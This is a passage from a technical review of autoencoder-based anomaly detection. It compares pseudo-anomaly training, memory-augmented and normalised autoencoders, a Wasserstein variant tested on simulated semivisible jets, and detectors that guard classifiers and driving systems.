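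Learned noise raised the AUROC to 0.946 on Ped2, 0.832 on Avenue and 0.732 on ShanghaiTech. The control was the same autoencoder trained with ordinary Gaussian noise at three strengths, and its best results were 0.933, 0.821 and 0.719. The video figures are the highest of five runs, so differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance. The gain was clearer on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where one category is normal and the other nine are anomalies. The AUROC there was 0.601 with normal data alone, 0.632 with the best Gaussian noise and 0.678 with learned noise. On network traffic, learned noise gave an F1 of 0.956, almost the same as the 0.955 for the best Gaussian noise.

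Skipped frames did better than learned noise on all three video collections, so an assumption about the anomalies helps when it is right. The learned method also requires the engineer to choose $\lambda$, which Astrid and colleagues set to 0.1 for video, 1 for network traffic and 10 for photographs. Larger values made detection worse on Ped2 but better on CIFAR-10, where the anomalies are whole categories of object and differ more from the normal data.

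### Push-pull training on degraded photographs

For the test on degraded photographs, Yamaç and colleagues trained on 8,693 clean images. They degraded a copy of each training crop with random combinations of blur, reduced resolution, sensor noise and JPEG compression. The resulting model's AUROC averaged 0.929 over the 16 degradation tests, compared with 0.504 without push-pull training.

The improvement came from reconstruction error rising much more on blurred video frames than on sharp ones. On the sharp frames, which were the normal data, the average PSNR fell from 63.04 to 43.42 decibels, so the error became about 90 times as large. It was still small, with a typical difference of less than two steps on a 256-level brightness scale. On the most blurred frames, the PSNR fell from 62.72 to 30.51 decibels, so the error became about 1,700 times as large.

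Push-pull training worsened detection of the lightest blur, lowering the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.608. After this training, the average PSNR was 43.42 decibels on the sharp frames and 42.55 on the lightly blurred ones, so the blur raised the error by only about 22%. Variation between scenes can easily mask such a small increase. The same training raised the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.760 at the next blur level and from 0.572 to above 0.998 at the strongest.

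### How much of the gain is ordinary denoising

Push-pull trains a model to restore altered inputs, as a denoising autoencoder does. To measure what the push adds, Yamaç and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the second term of the loss but keeps the alterations and the pull towards the original. They ran this control on four image collections, treating one class at a time as normal, and on Arrhythmia, a set of 452 heart records. They report AUROC for the image collections and F1 for Arrhythmia.

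| Data | Normal data only | Pull only ($\alpha = 0$) | Push and pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.608 | 0.631 | 0.677 |

Training the model to restore altered inputs helped on all five datasets. It accounts for about 80% of the improvement on MNIST but only about 15% on CIFAR-10.

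On CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 1$ gave an AUROC of 0.695, barely better than no push, and most of the gain appeared at $\alpha = 2$. For data that fit the ideal geometry exactly, a margin above 1 conflicts with returning the original. Yamaç and colleagues argue that real normal data lie near the ideal set of outputs but not exactly on it, which leaves some room for a larger margin. If a normal input lies at distance $\eta$ from that set, and the model can reproduce everything in the set, the push term can reach zero only when

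$$\alpha \le 1 + \frac{\eta}{\delta}.$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the push switches off only if the normal input lies at least as far from the set as the alteration moved it. That is unlikely when the alteration cuts an image into patches and shuffles them, so the push probably stays on for most inputs, and raising $\alpha$ further should make no difference. Performance levelled off at $\alpha = 2$ or 3, which fits this prediction.

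The degraded photographs have no such control, so some or even most of the rise from 0.504 to 0.929 could come from learning to restore images rather than from the push.

The scores in the table are also somewhat optimistic. Yamaç and colleagues tested each model every 20 training steps on validation data that included anomalies, and reported the test result for the best of the 100 versions this produced over 2,000 steps. They chose $\alpha$ on the validation data as well. An engineer without labelled anomalies could not make either choice this way. They selected the plain autoencoder's version by the same method, so the comparison is less biased than the individual scores, although push-pull training has more settings that can be tuned with the labels.

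### Training a second stage on the codes

Yamaç and colleagues also apply push-pull training to the latent space, in a method they call nested carving. They freeze a trained autoencoder and train a second one on its codes to preserve those of normal inputs and change those of altered ones. The first decoder then turns the second stage's output back into an image. Under ideal conditions, each new stage leaves the whole model able to produce fewer abnormal outputs but still all the normal ones.

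The results on handwritten digits partly support this account. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, adding a second stage trained only to reproduce the codes left the AUROC at 0.893. Its own code was wide enough to copy everything. Denoising gave 0.895 with or without the second stage. Push-pull training gave 0.897 with one stage and 0.909 with two, so it had little effect on these digits without the second stage.

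If the second stage removes outputs that combine features of the normal digits, it should help most where the first stage has join blindness, as it probably does when 1s are anomalies. With 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 as the normal digits, 1 was an anomaly and the second stage raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as the normal digits, the AUROC rose only from 0.921 to 0.922. But the gain was also small, from 0.842 to 0.850, when the normal digits were 2, 3, 6 and 9 and 1 was again an anomaly, so the 1s do not fully explain why the gains differ.

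The second stage improved results less on photographs. It raised the average for degraded images from 0.929 to 0.941 and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.713 to 0.717. The best earlier method in the CIFAR-10 comparison, by Ghafourian and colleagues, reached 0.696. On CIFAR-100 the two-stage model reached 0.689, well below the 0.788 reached by a method that learns to restore attributes removed from an image.

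### Training a classifier to find the alteration

Pseudo-anomalies can also be used to train a network to tell altered images from unaltered ones. *CutPaste* (2021) alters a normal image by cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere in the same image. After this training, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a density model fitted to the network's outputs on normal training images provides the anomaly score. The method does not use reconstruction error, so a defect that would be easy to reconstruct can still get a high score.

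DRAEM, introduced by Zavrtanik and colleagues in 2021, combines reconstruction with classification. It makes defects from a collection of texture photographs and Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern (*CSE* (2024)). One network restores the clean surface. A second network receives both the damaged and restored images and learns to mark the damaged pixels. The output is a map of the defect and an anomaly score (*GRD-Net* (2026)). Unlike squared error, which treats all differences of the same size alike, the second network can learn to ignore small differences that also occur on undamaged surfaces.

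The right alteration depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, with one category as normal, *CutPaste* reports an AUROC of 0.694 for its own method and 0.913 for a network trained to recognise how far an image has been rotated. On industrial defects, the rotation network did much worse than CutPaste. Moving a patch disturbs local texture, as a scratch does, while recognising a rotation requires knowledge of the whole object.

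### Does the model learn only the alterations it was shown?

A model trained on pasted patches could learn to remove pasted patches and still copy every other kind of anomaly. Some of the failures that Astrid and colleagues show in the surveillance experiments fit this objection. The model trained on patches had difficulty with a skateboarder whose board is almost invisible, so that only the speed is unusual. The model trained on skipped frames had difficulty with someone pushing a stroller at walking pace, where only the object is unusual. Both models, and the one trained on normal data alone, had difficulty with a very thin bicycle.

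The same caution applies to the theory, because Yamaç and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error only for the altered inputs used in training. If an alteration moves an input by $\delta$ and the model's output lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, then by the triangle inequality the error, which is the distance between the output and the altered input, is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$. For example, if $\delta = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the error is at least 2.5.

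They acknowledge that this guarantee is local to the sampled alterations. How far it extends depends on how quickly the network's output changes. If a change of size $r$ in the input moves the output by at most $Kr$, then an input at distance $r$ from the altered one has an error of at least

$$\delta - \varepsilon - (1 + K)\,r.$$

With $K = 2$, the lower bound in this example is 1 at a distance of 0.5 and falls to zero at about 0.83. The error may still be high beyond that distance, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

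In the pump example, suppose the plant has a third sensor that normally reads zero, and the engineer alters only this sensor, turning (5, 0, 0) into (5, 0, 3). Training then penalises faults in the third sensor but not (5, 5, 0), where both pumps are running. To fix join blindness, some alterations have to combine features of different normal groups. Small alterations also do not cover (100, 0, 0), so out-of-bounds reconstruction can remain.

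The best evidence against the objection would be a model that detects anomalies well even when they are unlike any alteration used in training. Yamaç and colleagues tested their photograph model on rain and underwater images, neither of which it had seen. The average AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater images. But the clean crops used as normal images came from a different collection than the anomalous images, so the model may have detected the difference between collections instead.

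Yamaç and colleagues' own measurements suggest that this matters. After push-pull training, the average PSNR was about 44 decibels on the clean crops but only 33.80 on sharp frames from another collection, GoPro. Three of the five sets of rainy photographs had lower average errors than these sharp frames. A detector with a threshold based on the crops would probably flag many sharp GoPro frames too. The underwater collection includes a reference version of each photograph, but the researchers used these references only to sort the images by severity. Using them as the normal images would have been a better test.

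The blur tests that compare each frame with its own sharp version give firmer evidence of transfer, although their training and test anomalies are more alike. The training blur came from simple mathematical filters, while the test blur came from averaging successive frames of high-speed video, which blurs moving objects more than the background. On GoPro, push-pull training raised the AUROC from 0.411 to 0.947, so what the model learned about blur was not limited to the filters used in training.

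DRAEM was designed partly to address the same objection. According to *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), training on synthetic anomalies leads to overfitting to their appearance, and DRAEM tries to reduce this by evaluating the original and restored images together. Zavrtanik (2022), in *DSR*, still found that DRAEM's restoring network could overfit to its simulated defects. DSR alters the image's internal features instead of its pixels. In the examples shown, it restored deformed objects more realistically than DRAEM, but a few examples cannot show how often this happens.

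Varying the strength of the alterations may also help. *TPA-AD* (2026) uses a reconstruction model to generate abnormal vibration recordings from recordings of healthy bearings. For three of its data sets, it sorts the generated recordings into five ranges of error and keeps 2,400 from each, so that the training examples include both slight and severe deviations. But they all come from one generator, which may not produce the patterns of a real fault.

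The engineer therefore has to choose the kind and strength of alteration without knowing what the anomalies will look like. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that this choice determines whether the method succeeds, and that labelled anomalies to guide it are usually unavailable. An engineer who knows the likely faults can imitate them, but one who knows less about future anomalies has less reason to expect a particular alteration to help.

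A higher AUROC also does not show why a detector improved. Bouman and Heskes call the results promising but object that Astrid and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from less out-of-bounds reconstruction. The average scores in the 2024 paper do not settle this. On Ped2, learned noise barely changed the average score of anomalous frames, from 0.615 to 0.617, but lowered the average for normal frames from 0.193 to 0.162. The drop could mean that the model reproduced normal frames better, or that its error on the worst frame grew, since scores are rescaled within each video. On CIFAR-10, where the rescaling covers the whole test set, the average score of anomalies rose from 0.742 to 0.777 and that of normal images stayed at 0.713, which is closer to the intended effect of reconstructing anomalies less well.

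The PSNR measurements by Yamaç and colleagues address the complaint more directly for blur, because they show the error growing much more on blurred frames than on sharp ones. They do not cover inputs far outside the training data. Running Bouman and Heskes's latent-space search on two networks, one trained with pseudo-anomalies and one without, would show how many such inputs remain.

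## Experiments that restrict what the model can reconstruct

Training on pseudo-anomalies raises the reconstruction error mainly on inputs with alterations like those an engineer chose. Two other methods use no altered data. A memory-augmented autoencoder must build every output from stored patterns of normal data. Training a normalised autoencoder includes searching for inputs that the model reproduces well and raising the error on those that don't resemble the normal data.

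### A memory of normal patterns

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory of $N$ vectors $m_1, \dots, m_N$ between the encoder and the decoder. The decoder never receives the input's code $z$. It receives a weighted average of the stored vectors, with larger weights for those more similar to $z$:

$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_i = \frac{z \cdot m_i}{\|z\|\,\|m_i\|}.$$

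The similarity $s_i$ is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before averaging, the model sets all weights below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. The threshold is usually between $1/N$ and $3/N$.

For example, if four stored vectors have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.5, their weights are 0.40, 0.36, 0.13 and 0.10. A threshold of 1/4 removes the last two, and the others become 0.52 and 0.48.

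Without this cut, every output would be a mixture of the whole memory. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the largest weight can be at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times the smallest. In a memory of 2,000 vectors, the size used for video, even a perfect match would get less than 0.4% of the total weight. Gong and colleagues were concerned that a complicated mixture could still reproduce an anomaly, so during training they also penalise the entropy of the weights, which is lowest when one vector has all the weight.

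Training adjusts the stored vectors along with the encoder and decoder, so the vectors come to represent common patterns in the normal data. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the average cannot lie outside the range of the stored vectors. If the thermometer model's stored codes run from 0 to 10, its highest possible output is (10, 10), and the reading (100, 100) has an error of at least 8,100. The memory therefore prevents out-of-bounds reconstruction far from the data, but it does not necessarily prevent join blindness. In the pump example, if the decoder is linear, an equal mixture of the codes for (10, 0) and (0, 10) decodes to (5, 5).

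### Results and the cost to normal inputs

Gong and colleagues compared the full model with a plain autoencoder and with a version that had the memory but neither the cut nor the entropy penalty. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they treated one class at a time as normal. For KDDCUP, a network traffic dataset, they treated attacks as the normal data because attacks are so common in it. The scores are F1 for KDDCUP and AUROC for the rest.

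| Data | Plain autoencoder | Memory only | Memory, cut and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Ped2 video | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Avenue video | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech video | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |
| KDDCUP | 0.934 | 0.936 | 0.964 |

The full model performed best on all six, but the gains were small. On Ped2, adding a penalty on large codes to a plain autoencoder raised its score to 0.929, about half of the full model's improvement, so some of the benefit may come from ordinary regularisation. The digit examples do show the intended effect. Given a 9, a model trained on 5s returned a 5 of similar shape, while the plain autoencoder returned the 9.

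For video, the model looks up each small area of the clip in the memory separately. The memory therefore restricts what each area can contain more than how the areas fit together.

The restriction also applies to normal inputs. If the thermometer model stored only the codes 0 and 10 and used one of them for each output, the normal reading (5, 5) would come back as (0, 0) or (10, 10), with an error of 25. A larger memory would reduce this error, but it could also allow more abnormal outputs. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, also argue that a memory can cause large errors on normal inputs because it limits generalisation. Gong and colleagues report how well the errors separate normal inputs from anomalies, but not how much the memory raises the errors on normal inputs. Rare but legitimate states are the most likely to be reconstructed badly, because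 storing them does little to reduce the total training error.

### Treating the error as an energy

Yoon and colleagues instead restrict the model through its loss. They treat the reconstruction error $E(x)$ as an energy, a quantity that is low for probable inputs, and use it to define a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{\Omega}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx.$$

(The full version divides the energy by a constant called the temperature, which is 1 here.) Dividing by $\Omega$ makes the total probability 1, which gives the normalised autoencoder its name. The name doesn't refer to normal data. Because the total is fixed, a low error on unfamiliar inputs leaves less probability for familiar ones.

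Training makes the normal data as probable as possible by minimising the average of

$$-\log p(x) = E(x) + \log \Omega.$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss. The second penalises low error anywhere, including where there are no data. Computing $\Omega$ for images is infeasible, but training needs only its gradient with respect to the model's weights:

$$\nabla \log \Omega = \frac{1}{\Omega}\int \nabla e^{-E(x)}\,dx = -\int p(x)\,\nabla E(x)\,dx.$$

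The last integral is the average of $\nabla E$ over inputs drawn from $p$. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla E(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[\nabla E(x')\big].$$

In practice, the loss is the average error on a batch of training data minus the average error on a batch of samples from the model's own distribution. Each update lowers the error on the training data and raises the error on the samples.

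Suppose only three inputs are possible: A, which makes up all the normal data, and two outliers, B and C. The model reproduces A and B perfectly and C with an error of 3. It therefore assigns them probabilities of about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so B makes up nearly half the samples although it never occurs in the training data. The updates raise B's error. The samples also push A's error up, but the training data push it down more strongly. Once B's error reaches 3, the normalised loss has fallen from 0.72 to 0.09. The ordinary loss is zero throughout, so minimising it would not raise B's error. In general, the upward and downward pushes cancel when the model's distribution matches the data.

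Normalisation also rules out the linear model's worst failure, zero error along a line that extends forever, because $\Omega$ would then be infinite and the distribution would not exist. Yoon and colleagues show that a linear normalised autoencoder with a code at least as wide as its input learns a Gaussian with the same covariance as the training data. For the Gaussian cloud with variances 4 and 1, the ordinary model gave the distant point (20, 0) an error of 0. The normalised model reconstructs it as about (12.9, 0), with a summed squared error of 50. It also reconstructs normal points imperfectly, with an error of 0.5 at (2, 0), one standard deviation from the centre.

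### Drawing samples with Langevin steps

To draw samples from $p$, Yoon and colleagues start from some input and repeatedly apply a Langevin step,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \lambda\,\nabla_x E(x_t) + \sigma\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the input towards lower error, and the noise keeps all the samples from ending up at the lowest points. If $\sigma^2 = 2\lambda$ and the steps are small, the samples follow $p$ after enough of them.

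This can take many steps. In the linear example, the error along the first axis is $x^2/8$, so its slope at $x = 20$ is 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one step moves the input to 19.5, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Without the noise, the input would reach $x = 2$ after about 90 steps. Each step requires computing a gradient through the network, and training needs new samples at every update.

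The result therefore depends on where the search starts. A common method, contrastive divergence, starts from training examples and takes a few steps. It rarely reaches areas of low error far from the data, so training doesn't raise the error there. Yoon and colleagues start from the decoder's outputs, because inputs that a trained autoencoder reproduces well tend to be close to something its decoder can produce. They first take 10 to 20 Langevin steps in the latent space, looking for codes whose decoded images have low error, and then 40 to 50 steps on the image itself. Training then raises the error on the images they find. Bouman and Heskes later used a similar search of the latent space to test a finished network.

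### Results on digits and photographs

The plain and normalised autoencoders in this comparison have the same architecture:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Plain: AUROC | Normalised: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | The tenth digit (average of ten choices) | 0.677 | 0.955 |
| All digits except 1 | 1s | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| All digits | Digits with one half erased | 0.523 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
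| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of a single grey | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |

The large gains on house numbers and plain grey images suggest the method reduces complexity bias. According to Yoon and colleagues, the decoder can often produce simple images, so the search finds them and training raises their reconstruction error.

The starting point accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On the ten digit tasks, the same model trained with contrastive divergence averaged 0.679, almost the same as the plain autoencoder.

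The comparison probably exaggerates the normalised autoencoder's advantage over a plain one with a well-chosen code width. Yoon and colleagues chose each model's width using a separate set of anomalies, which for the digit tasks were images of a single shade of grey. With 9s as the anomalies, the plain autoencoder scored 0.537 and the normalised one 0.934. But in a shorter experiment on the same task, a plain autoencoder with a code of 8 numbers scored 0.825, while the normalised one scored only 0.723 at that width. The normalised autoencoder did better with wider codes, scoring 0.926 with 32 numbers and at least 0.830 at every width tested from 16 to 128. Doing well over a wide range of widths is a real advantage, because an engineer without examples of 9s would not know that 8 was the best width for the plain model.

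Other settings mattered just as much. The normalised autoencoder's AUROC on 9s was 0.945 when it first had 50 epochs of ordinary training and 0.552 when it had none. In another set of runs, the AUROC was 0.957 when the codes were constrained to the surface of a sphere and 0.662 when they were not.

### A standard autoencoder fails on semivisible jets

The method's most detailed test in physics has been on semivisible jets, hypothetical sprays that contain both ordinary particles and invisible dark matter. The CMS Collaboration, which runs a detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, reported the test in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), since published in the journal *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*. The normal data were 47,000 simulated jets from collisions that produce a top quark and its antiparticle. Eight numbers described each jet, including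 its width, its mass and how well it fits a pattern of two or three smaller sprays. The autoencoder had only 534 trainable parameters and compressed each jet into a code of six numbers.

The standard autoencoder's AUROC rose early in training, then fell back to about 0.5 as the error on normal jets kept shrinking. Codes of two to five numbers gave similar results, so the cause was not an overly wide bottleneck. Seidita (2024), in *Advanced anomaly detection algorithms to search for semivisible jets*, notes that an autoencoder trained on QCD jets detects semivisible jets. He attributes the failure to the variety of top-quark jets, which include the patterns found in QCD jets and others as well. A model that learns to interpolate among them also reproduces semivisible jets.

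### Two ways the normalised version broke down

The collaboration then trained a normalised autoencoder on the same jets. Its loss, the error on training data minus the error on samples, has no lower limit. If the training error rises from 0.3 to 1 and the sample error from 0.3 to 100, the loss falls from 0 to −99, even though the model has become worse at reproducing normal data. In the CMS experiment, both errors began to grow without limit after about 275 epochs. The steep gradients then pushed the samples to the edges of the allowed range. Yoon and colleagues had added a penalty on large sample errors to prevent this.

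The collaboration replaced the difference $E_+ - E_-$ in the loss with $\log\cosh(E_+ - E_-)$, where $E_+$ is the average error on training data and $E_-$ is the average error on samples. The new term is zero when the two averages are equal and positive otherwise, so driving $E_-$ far above $E_+$ no longer lowers the loss. Training became stable, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUROC began to fall while the two averages stayed equal.

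The model's samples can have the same average error as the training data without resembling it. Suppose the thermometer model has an error of 0.1 on every pair of equal readings from 0 to 100, and its samples spread over that whole range. The training readings lie between 0 and 10, but both sets have an average error of about 0.1. The loss is therefore close to zero, even though the model reproduces (100, 100) as well as it reproduces normal readings.

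### Minimising the Wasserstein distance

To detect this mismatch, the collaboration measured the Wasserstein distance between the training data and the samples:

$$W = \inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \gamma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a way of pairing training examples $x$ with samples $x'$, and $W$ is the smallest average distance over all pairings. For a single thermometer with training readings of 0, 5 and 10, samples at 0, 50 and 100 give distances of 0, 45 and 90, so $W$ is 45. For samples at 1, 5 and 9, $W$ is 0.67.

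The distance rose when the AUROC began to fall, so it could be used to decide when to stop training without any examples of semivisible jets. The collaboration then used the distance as the loss and called the result a Wasserstein normalised autoencoder. The network's weights affect $W$ only through the positions of the samples, so each update has to trace the weights' effect back through every Langevin step. The update then changes the slopes of the reconstruction error so that the next samples end up closer to the data.

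Earlier presentations by members of the collaboration give preliminary AUROCs. *Unsupervised tagging of semivisible jets with normalized autoencoders in CMS* (Eble) reports averages over ten trainings each of the standard and normalised models. The normalised model used the log-cosh loss with an extra term, and the Wasserstein distance determined when to stop training. A later talk with the same title (Eble, de Cosa and colleagues, 2024) gives results for the Wasserstein version. The table covers one assumed mass, 2,000 GeV, for the particle that links ordinary matter to dark matter.

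| Share of dark particles that are invisible | Standard | Normalised | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.510 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
| 30% | 0.492 | 0.711 | 0.740 |
| 50% | 0.486 | 0.685 | 0.710 |
| 70% | 0.506 | 0.681 | 0.688 |

Over these four cases and four other masses, the average AUROCs are 0.494, 0.705 and 0.731, so even the highest is modest. Most of the improvement comes from normalisation. The Wasserstein loss adds about 0.03, not much more than the variation of up to 0.02 that the collaboration found when retraining the final model. Its clearer benefit is that training no longer diverges or collapses, and researchers can choose which version to keep by finding the lowest distance on validation data.

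The Wasserstein version worked just as well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which is good evidence that the loss can restrict what the model can reconstruct without a bottleneck. When the collaboration swapped the roles of the two jet types and trained on semivisible jets, the Wasserstein version could detect top-quark jets, but a standard autoencoder could not.

The method is only partly independent of the signal, although the collaboration describes it as independent. They chose the sampling settings to maximise the AUROC on semivisible jets, while requiring that the samples match the normal data and that the Wasserstein distance be as small as possible. These conditions ruled out some settings with higher AUROCs, which limits the tuning bias, but the scores may still be somewhat optimistic.

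### Sampling costs, high dimensions and untested fields

Sampling makes training slow. Yoon and colleagues needed ten minutes per epoch on the digits with one graphics processor, or more than eight hours for all 50 epochs. In the CMS version, calculating the Wasserstein distance took about 90% of the time for each batch. The calculation time grew with the square of the batch size, and with batches of 4,096 jets, training could take up to ten times as long as for the normalised autoencoder. Scoring a new input takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder, since it requires no sampling.

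The number of dimensions may be a harder limit. For a general distribution in $d$ dimensions, the gap between the Wasserstein distance estimated from $n$ samples and the true one can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the gap takes 256 times as many samples with eight variables, and $2^{784}$ times as many with the 784 pixels of a digit image. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the problem may be less severe in practice. The collaboration suggests replacing the distance with an average of one-dimensional distances, which avoids this slowdown, but did not test it. Yoon and colleagues showed that the original loss can work on small images, but these experiments do not show the same for the Wasserstein loss.

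The tests of normalised autoencoders also cover few kinds of data. Yoon and colleagues used small images, and the CMS Collaboration used simulated jets. Neither used data from machine sensors, network traffic or medical scans. Simulation let the collaboration train on data with no anomalies, whereas recorded collisions might already contain the new particles. For that case, the collaboration proposes repeatedly retraining on the jets with the lowest errors, but leaves this for future work.

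## Comparisons with other detectors that guard classifiers and controllers

Anomaly detection is sometimes used to protect another model. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will also give one of those labels to an image of a house number, often with high confidence. A controller will keep outputting actions after a sensor fails. Engineers can add a detector that flags inputs that differ from the model's training data. It can also use information from the model itself, such as a classifier's internal features or a controller's actions.

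*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system that stops a car for pedestrians in a driving simulator. One network looks for pedestrians in the camera image, and an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder's code has 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the size of its input. If the mean squared reconstruction error exceeds 0.004, the system rejects the object. This should keep the car from braking for objects that are not pedestrians, such as the cones and spheres in the tests. A rejected object stays rejected in every later frame, so one high error on a real pedestrian could keep the car from braking. The autoencoder was so unreliable on close-up images that Borg and colleagues switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

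### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input does not always cause an error. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should also work under black ceilings, but a detector that reconstructs the whole image may raise an alarm there. A detector can also miss errors on familiar inputs. A classifier may have failed to learn a traffic sign that appeared in its training images, and an autoencoder trained on the same images may reproduce that sign well and give no warning.

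Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, 60 of them on unfamiliar inputs, and the detector flags 80% of those 60 and none of the other 40. It catches 48 errors and misses 52. The experiments below measure how well detectors separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, so they do not show how many of the guarded model's errors a detector catches.

### Adding distance in the latent space

The thermometer model reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, but the code for that reading, 100, is far from the codes of normal readings. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore added a measure of how unusual the code is. If the training codes have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a code $z$ is

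$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}.$$

For a code of one number, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the thermometer codes have mean 5 and standard deviation 3, the code 100 is about 32 standard deviations away. For a code of several numbers, the distance also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two code numbers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two numbers rarely move in opposite directions.

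Denouden and colleagues divided the distance and the reconstruction error by their standard deviations on normal validation images, then added them. This stops either measure from dominating and requires no anomalies. They tested the score on handwritten digits, with one digit as normal and the other nine as anomalies. In their main comparison, the combined score had a higher AUROC than the error alone for eight of the ten digits. It did slightly worse for 1s and much worse for 5s, but the comparison for 5s used a code of two numbers, which happened to suit the error alone. The AUROCs for 5s at other widths look quite different:

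| Code width | Error alone | Error plus distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| 32 | 0.807 | 0.944 |
| 128 | 0.732 | 0.885 |
| 512 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| 798 | 0.731 | 0.635 |

Reconstruction error detected less well as the code widened, and the distance made up for much of that loss, up to a point. At a width of 798 numbers, the distance made detection worse, possibly because its covariance matrix has 318,801 separate entries and each model trained on only about 5,000 images.

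### When an anomaly has an ordinary code

The distance cannot detect an anomaly that has the same code as a normal input, which can happen because the encoder discards information. The decoder then returns something normal, and the reconstruction error is high if the anomaly looks very different from that output. In the nonlinear pump model, (5, 5) has the code 0, the same as when both pumps are off, but its error is 25. A small lesion is harder to detect because it may barely change the code and add little to the error.

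Normal data that come in several groups cause another problem. Suppose that exactly one of the two pumps runs at any time, each for half the time, with a flow spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the model copies both readings into a two-number code. Every reading, normal or abnormal, then has zero error. The codes for normal readings have mean (2.5, 2.5). The reading (5, 5), which is abnormal because both pumps are running, has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.73, while the normal reading (10, 0) has a distance of 2.45, so the combined score ranks the normal reading as more unusual. The normal codes lie along two lines, and a single mean and covariance cannot represent the gap between them.

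Denouden and colleagues trained on one digit at a time, which largely avoids this problem, and left the case of several normal classes for future work. When the classes are labelled, a detector can instead measure the distance to the nearest class. A detector that guards a classifier usually has such labels.

### Reconstructing a classifier's features

A detector can also share part of the network it guards. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) freezes a trained network that labels every pixel of a road scene, then trains a second decoder to reconstruct the image from that network's features. The detector therefore needs no encoder of its own, and the labelling accuracy doesn't change.

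In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) argues that a low reconstruction error is informative only if the input's code lies among the normal codes and the decoder can reproduce normal data well. Compressing the normal codes into a small region that they nearly fill makes codes outside that region easy to recognise, but such a small region cannot hold all the detail of an image. Zhou therefore reconstructs features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which leave out much of the detail that does not help to tell classes apart.

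The encoder turns these features into one score per class, then turns the scores into probabilities. One decoder rebuilds the features from the scores, and another rebuilds the scores from the probabilities. The final measure multiplies three quantities, one based on the highest class probability and one on each of the two reconstruction errors. An image similar to the training data should have a high top class probability and low reconstruction errors.

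Classifiers tend to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar inputs, and shorter vectors tend to have smaller reconstruction errors. If a normal input has a feature vector of length 10 and an error of 1, and an unfamiliar input has one of length 4 and an error of 0.8, the unfamiliar input looks more normal. Zhou divides each error by the vector's length, which gives 0.1 for the normal input and 0.2 for the unfamiliar one.

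To measure the effect of each change, Zhou started from an earlier image autoencoder and modified it step by step. The normal data were CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes, and the anomalies came from other photograph collections. The AUROCs were:

| What the detector reconstructs | TinyImageNet crops | LSUN crops | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.892 | 0.700 | 0.863 |
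| Features | 0.367 | 0.075 | 0.574 |
| Features, with error divided by length | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.965 |
| Features, full method | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

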